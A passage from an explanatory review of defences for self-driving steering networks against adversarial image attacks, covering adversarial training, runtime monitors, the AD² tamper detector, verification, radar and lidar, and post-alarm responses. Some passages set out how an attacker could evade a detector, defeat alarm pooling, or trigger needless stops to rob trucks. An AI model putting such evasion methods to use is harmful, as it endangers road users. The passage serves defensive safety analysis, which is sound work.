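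Larger networks tolerated the training better than the basic one, which had 440,000 weights. But at the larger budgets no network drove safely even in summer and winter, and no adversarially trained network could handle autumn and night. Across this task and two others in robotics, Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss in accuracy outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. The driving runs varied the season and the light but included no attacks, so they measured how much adversarial training worsened ordinary driving, not how much it would help a car under attack.

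One plausible cause is that the training discourages the network from using faint cues. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps can darken lane paint by 8 and brighten the asphalt by 8, which erases any line up to 16 steps brighter than the road. A network that learns to steer without such lines will do worse at night or on a worn road, where they may be the only cues available.

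Network size may also matter. Lechner and colleagues cite a proof that smoothly fitting *n* training examples of *d* values each requires at least *nd* weights. For 10,000 images of the size they used, that is 230 million weights, 30 times as many as in their largest network. Road images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, so the real requirement may be much lower.

*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) limits the loss of accuracy by training networks on both clean and altered inputs together. These networks predict how road users will move, so the results don't show how much accuracy a steering network would keep.

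Even successful adversarial training protects only against the kind of change used in training. It does little against billboards, which change some pixels by far more than 8 steps, and does not help with debris.

Nadella and colleagues changed the network's design instead. They added attention modules, which give more weight to some regions of the image, and this lowered the error on clean images by 6% to 7%. On recorded images under an iterative gradient attack, the modules reduced one network's mean squared error from 4.76 to 2.58, which corresponds to a drop in typical error from 125 to 92 degrees. The typical error without an attack was about 13 degrees, so the network was still useless under attack. The test is also questionable, because raising the attack's budget 300-fold barely increased the error.

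### Flagging unfamiliar images

A runtime monitor checks the system while it drives and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) describes SelfOracle, which uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary driving rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than ordinary ones. The reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, therefore indicates how unfamiliar an image is.

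SelfOracle averages this error over recent frames so that a single odd image doesn't set off the alarm. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving, then sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of errors in normal driving should exceed it.

SelfOracle was tested on the steering networks DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur in Udacity's simulator, with darkness, rain, snow and fog added gradually. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the best version warned of 77% of crashes and departures from the road, more than four seconds ahead. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught 56%, and at stricter settings it caught almost nothing. The paper's introduction reports the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but its results give 4.6% for that setting.

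An attack or an obstacle may barely affect the reconstruction error, unlike bad weather, which changes the whole image. In the paper's example for DAVE-2, normal images have an average error of about 0.038, and the 1% threshold is about 0.065. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the autoencoder fails to rebuild the added pattern, changing every value by 8 brightness steps adds only about 0.001. Placing the 60-centimetre box from the earlier example 20 metres ahead adds about 0.0001. Both increases are calculated, and Stocco and Calzana tested neither attacks nor debris. *DeepGuard* (2021) describes another monitor based on reconstruction error, which would have the same difficulty if it also averages the error over the whole image.

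### Comparing repeated predictions

Other monitors check whether several predictions for the same image differ. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) used Monte Carlo dropout, running each image through a version of PilotNet 128 times. Stocco and colleagues later used the same method to choose physical tests.

For a network that outputs a single angle, the spread of its predictions across repeated passes barely helped identify dangerous steering, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Squared-error training may be part of the reason, because it can teach a network to average left and right swerves. Such a network may steer straight at an obstacle on every pass, with almost no spread in its predictions.

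A second version chose among 200 steering ranges and gave each one a probability. Here the team could use mutual information:

I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of how widely a prediction spreads its probability. Mutual information detects disagreement between passes, so it can miss a choice that is equally unclear in every pass. If half the passes put all their probability on left and the other half put it all on right, mutual information is 0.69 in natural units, above the alarm threshold of 0.501. If every pass gives left and right equal probability, mutual information is zero.

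This version scored 0.77 at identifying dangerous steering. Three seconds before a crash, the monitor correctly warned 73% of the time, but it also raised an alarm in 28% of normal cases.

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) got better results from a deep ensemble. They trained several copies of DAVE-2 from different random starting weights and measured how much their steering angles differed. The copies tend to disagree more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

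| Monitor | Failures caught | Alarms that were correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |

*Average results in Udacity's simulator, one to three seconds before the car left the road, as measured by Grewal and colleagues.*

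Dropout did far better here than in the 2018 test, probably because the task was easier. Many of the 265 failures happened in rain, snow, fog or darkness, whereas the earlier test involved detecting wrong steering angles on ordinary images. Failures were also easier to predict shortly before they happened, and the ensemble of five caught all of them one second ahead but 84% three seconds ahead.

The share of correct alarms would be much lower on a real road. The test set had hundreds of failures and only three runs in normal conditions with a sound network, so false alarms had few chances to occur. The team also tested the ensembles on recordings of drives by other networks, so the alarms could not affect the car. The results show that ensembles can recognise a dangerous situation, but they do not show that an ensemble would have noticed its own mistake and prevented a crash.

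An ensemble may offer some protection against attacks too. Deng and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network seldom fooled another, so an attack on one member would make its output differ from the others'. But an attacker with copies of all five networks could optimise the image against all of them.

### Detecting tampered images

*AD²* describes a detector trained to recognise specific attacks, along with tests of how those attacks affect a moving car. Two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, each drove a 1,130-metre route through heavy traffic in the CARLA simulator. Both combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but the attacks altered only the camera images.

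The first attack imitated the blur caused by sound waves, and the second imitated electromagnetic interference. The third added faint traces of ghost objects within a fixed limit on pixel changes. The attacker could not query the driving system or see its weights.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, for example, so a car that finishes the route after two such collisions scores 36.

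| Attack on the cameras | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur, every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur, every 4th frame | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur, every 11th frame | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, every frame | 5.4 | 50.0 |
| Ghost objects, every 11th frame | 60.0 | 42.0 |
| Strong interference, every frame | 0.26 | 60.0 |
| Strong interference, every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |

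*Driving scores out of 100 reported in AD². The ghost objects used the larger of two pixel budgets.*

Under continuous blur, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights, while Interfuser completed 9% of the route and strayed an average of 5 metres from the lane centre. The other attacks had less consistent effects. Strong interference in every fourth frame had no effect on Transfuser. Interfuser scored higher under some attacks than without one, because it drove so cautiously in the unattacked run that it ran out of time. Each score seems to come from one run, so small differences between scores mean little.

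The detector compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, and compares the current frame with the previous one. Tampering can make the views disagree or cause a sudden change between frames. It classifies each set of images as clean, blurred, containing ghost objects or affected by interference. The detector has 1.1 million weights and runs in 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

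On 4,450 test samples from a route not used in training, the detector identified every attack and raised no alarm on the 1,780 clean samples. But it had trained on the same three attacks, and a new kind of attack might not resemble any of them. Two methods that learned only from clean images could distinguish blurred images from clean ones, but not images with ghost objects or interference.

The paper assumes that attackers do not know about the detector. This matters because an attacker with a copy of it could search for a change that misleads the car and also passes as clean:

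maximise |f(x + η) − f(x)| − λ·D(x + η), subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε

D is the detector's score for an attack, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to escaping detection. A detector's perfect result against attacks that weren't designed to evade it is weak evidence that it would catch this one. *AD²* itself cites a paper by Carlini and Wagner about bypassing ten earlier detection methods.

According to the paper, evading the detector with sound or electromagnetic signals would require very precise patterns, which background noise would disturb. This argument is reasonable for two of the three attacks, but it doesn't apply to the ghost objects, because an attacker who edits the digital image controls every pixel.

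This kind of detector might also miss a printed billboard. The billboard is a real object, so overlapping cameras record it in the same place, and its image grows smoothly from one frame to the next, like that of any other sign.

### False alarms and delay

At 20 frames a second, a monitor checks 72,000 frames an hour. If it wrongly flags only 0.1% of them, it still raises 72 false alarms an hour. If real attacks occur once in 1,000 hours of driving, it raises 72,000 false alarms for each real attack.

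The perfect result in *AD²* does not rule out such a rate. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have a 17% chance of classifying 1,780 independent clean samples without an error. Showing that the rate is below one alarm an hour would take about 216,000 clean samples without an error. SelfOracle classifies stretches of about three seconds, or 1,200 an hour, so its 4.6% false-alarm rate means roughly 55 false alarms an hour.

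The usual way to reduce false alarms is to combine the results of several frames. For example, the car might respond only after three alarms in a row. This would delay the response by only a tenth of a second, and if errors on different frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 14,000 hours.

Errors on neighbouring frames are correlated, though, because the images are nearly identical. Low sun might cause a false alarm on every frame for a second. The 72 false alarms would then come in three or four bursts an hour, and a three-frame rwould remove none of them. Waiting longer than a second would remove them, but at 40 mph the car travels 18 metres in a second. In the bicycle model, a 16.24-degree steering-wheel error at that speed takes a car out of its lane in 0.91 seconds, before the alarm would sound.

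Pooling alarms across frames also lets an attacker evade the monitor. Blurring every 11th frame cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 36 without altering two frames in a row. A rule that requires consecutive alarms would never respond to this attack. A rule that counts alarms over a longer window would respond, but the window has to cover at least 12 frames to include two altered ones.

### Proving limits on the steering

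Formal verification tries to prove that no input change within the allowed limits can shift the steering by more than a set amount. A proof covers every such change, including those that testing with attacks might miss.

Lechner and colleagues note that an exact check is NP-hard and isn't feasible for networks of the usual size. NP-hard means that the running time of every known method can grow explosively with the size of the network. The difficulty comes from units that switch on and off, such as the common ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through. If a disturbance could switch 20 units, there are up to about a million combinations to check, and for 40 units, up to about a trillion. A larger disturbance can switch more units, so the difficulty grows with the size of the allowed disturbance as well as with the size of the network.

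DAVE-2 has about 107,000 units before its output, based on the layer sizes NVIDIA published. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Later tools handle larger networks, often by calculating bounds instead of checking every case.

Bounds are faster to compute but can be too loose to be useful. Suppose two units both copy the brightness of one pixel, and the output is the first minus the second, so it is always zero. If the brightness can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, bounding each unit separately gives an output range of −0.2 to +0.2. Over many layers, these overestimates can add up until the method cannot prove anything about the steering.

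A proof that limits how much the steering can change usually covers only small changes to one given image, while a car sees new images all the time. The original angle could also be wrong, since the proof limits only the change from it. Even a proven limit of one degree at the steering wheel would let a car at 40 mph leave its lane in 3.7 seconds if the error stayed constant and nothing corrected it.

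Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, used repeated simulation to get a weaker guarantee about the drive itself. To estimate the probability of a safe run to within θ, with a chance γ of missing that accuracy, they needed more than

*n* = ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

simulated runs. For an accuracy of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, this is 738 runs. For a tenth of a percentage point it is 1.8 million. The method works for any size of network, but the guarantee covers only the situations that the simulator generates. On a roundabout, one network drove perfectly in the weather it had trained on, and its estimated safety fell to 58% once the tests included other weather and rain.

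### Radar, lidar and a separate brake

A second kind of sensor can detect an obstacle that the camera network ignores. Radar works in darkness and in most weather, and it reflects strongly from metal. But according to *AD²*, wood is virtually transparent to radar, so a pallet could go undetected. Radar also picks up signs, bridges and parked cars, and the software has to determine which of these stationary objects to ignore.

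Lidar measures an object's position precisely and doesn't depend on daylight. But it detects dark surfaces poorly and leaves gaps between its beams, so it can miss a tyre lying flat, which is both dark and low. If the beams are 0.4 degrees apart, neighbouring ones are 42 centimetres apart at 60 metres, and an object 20 centimetres high can fall between them.

Adding a sensor is not enough if the same network processes all the data. Transfuser and Interfuser both had working lidar when blurred camera images ruined their driving. Interfuser also has a safety controller that limits its commands, which probably explains why it did better against several attacks. But the controller relies on a map of nearby objects that comes from the same network that receives the camera images, and continuous blur still lowered Interfuser's score to 1.5.

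An independent emergency brake avoids this weakness if it has its own sensor and its own path to the brakes. When debris or a roadblock fills the lane, it doesn't steer left or right, so it cannot fail by averaging the two. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs 23 metres to stop from 40 mph and 70 metres from 70 mph. Braking too late to stop still reduces the impact speed. A car at 40 mph that starts to brake 15 metres before a barrier hits it at about 23 mph, with a third of its original kinetic energy.

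Emergency braking does little to correct wrong steering. A car that drifts off the road or into the oncoming lane may have nothing in front of it until it is too late to stop. Emergency braking did not prevent the collisions in Sato and colleagues' real-car trials. It can also stop the car needlessly, for instance when its sensor cannot distinguish a plastic bag from a solid object.

### What to do after an alarm

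In 2019, Michelmore and colleagues connected a monitor to the car's controls that measured what percentage of the network's repeated predictions fell close to the chosen steering angle. If fewer than 70% did, the car slowed and warned the driver. Below 60%, it braked and asked the driver to take over. High mutual information on its own only slowed the car.

The researchers tested the monitor in CARLA with a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead. In unfamiliar conditions, the network alone never completed the run safely, but with the monitor it did so in about 90% of runs. In familiar conditions, the car drove safely with no unnecessary stops, though the margin of error was 5 percentage points, so they could still occur on up to one drive in 20. This is the most direct evidence that a monitor can prevent a steering network's collisions, but it comes from one simulated scene, and the researchers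 set the thresholds after watching how uncertainty rose as the car approached the obstacle.

The simulated road had no traffic behind the car. At 70 mph, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react travels 78 metres before braking. If the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind then brakes equally hard, they collide unless the gap was at least 78 metres. A two-second gap at that speed is only 63 metres.

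Gentler braking gives the traffic behind more time. If the car slows at 2 metres per second squared, the same following driver loses only about 9 metres of the gap. But the car then takes 16 seconds and 245 metres to stop, and it must be steered throughout. If the alarm means that the network's steering is unreliable, the network should not steer during the stop. A driver may need several seconds to take over, and Tesla's recall over inattentive drivers shows that designers cannot assume that the driver is paying attention.

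*AD²* suggests switching to a backup controller that could park the car safely, but leaves this for later work. The backup would need its own way of finding the lane and a safe place to stop, using data that the attack has not altered. For a network with only one camera, that means adding another sensor.

The right response also depends on the cause of the alarm. If the camera image is suspect but the road ahead is clear, the car should slow gently and leave the lane if it can, while a car approaching a barrier may have to brake as hard as possible. A monitor that only detects unfamiliar images cannot distinguish these cases, but an independent distance sensor often can.

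Attackers can exploit automatic stopping. If a truck halted at every alarm, a cargo thief could insert any strange pattern into the camera stream instead of a fake stop sign. This attack becomes easier the more readily a vehicle stops after an alarm.
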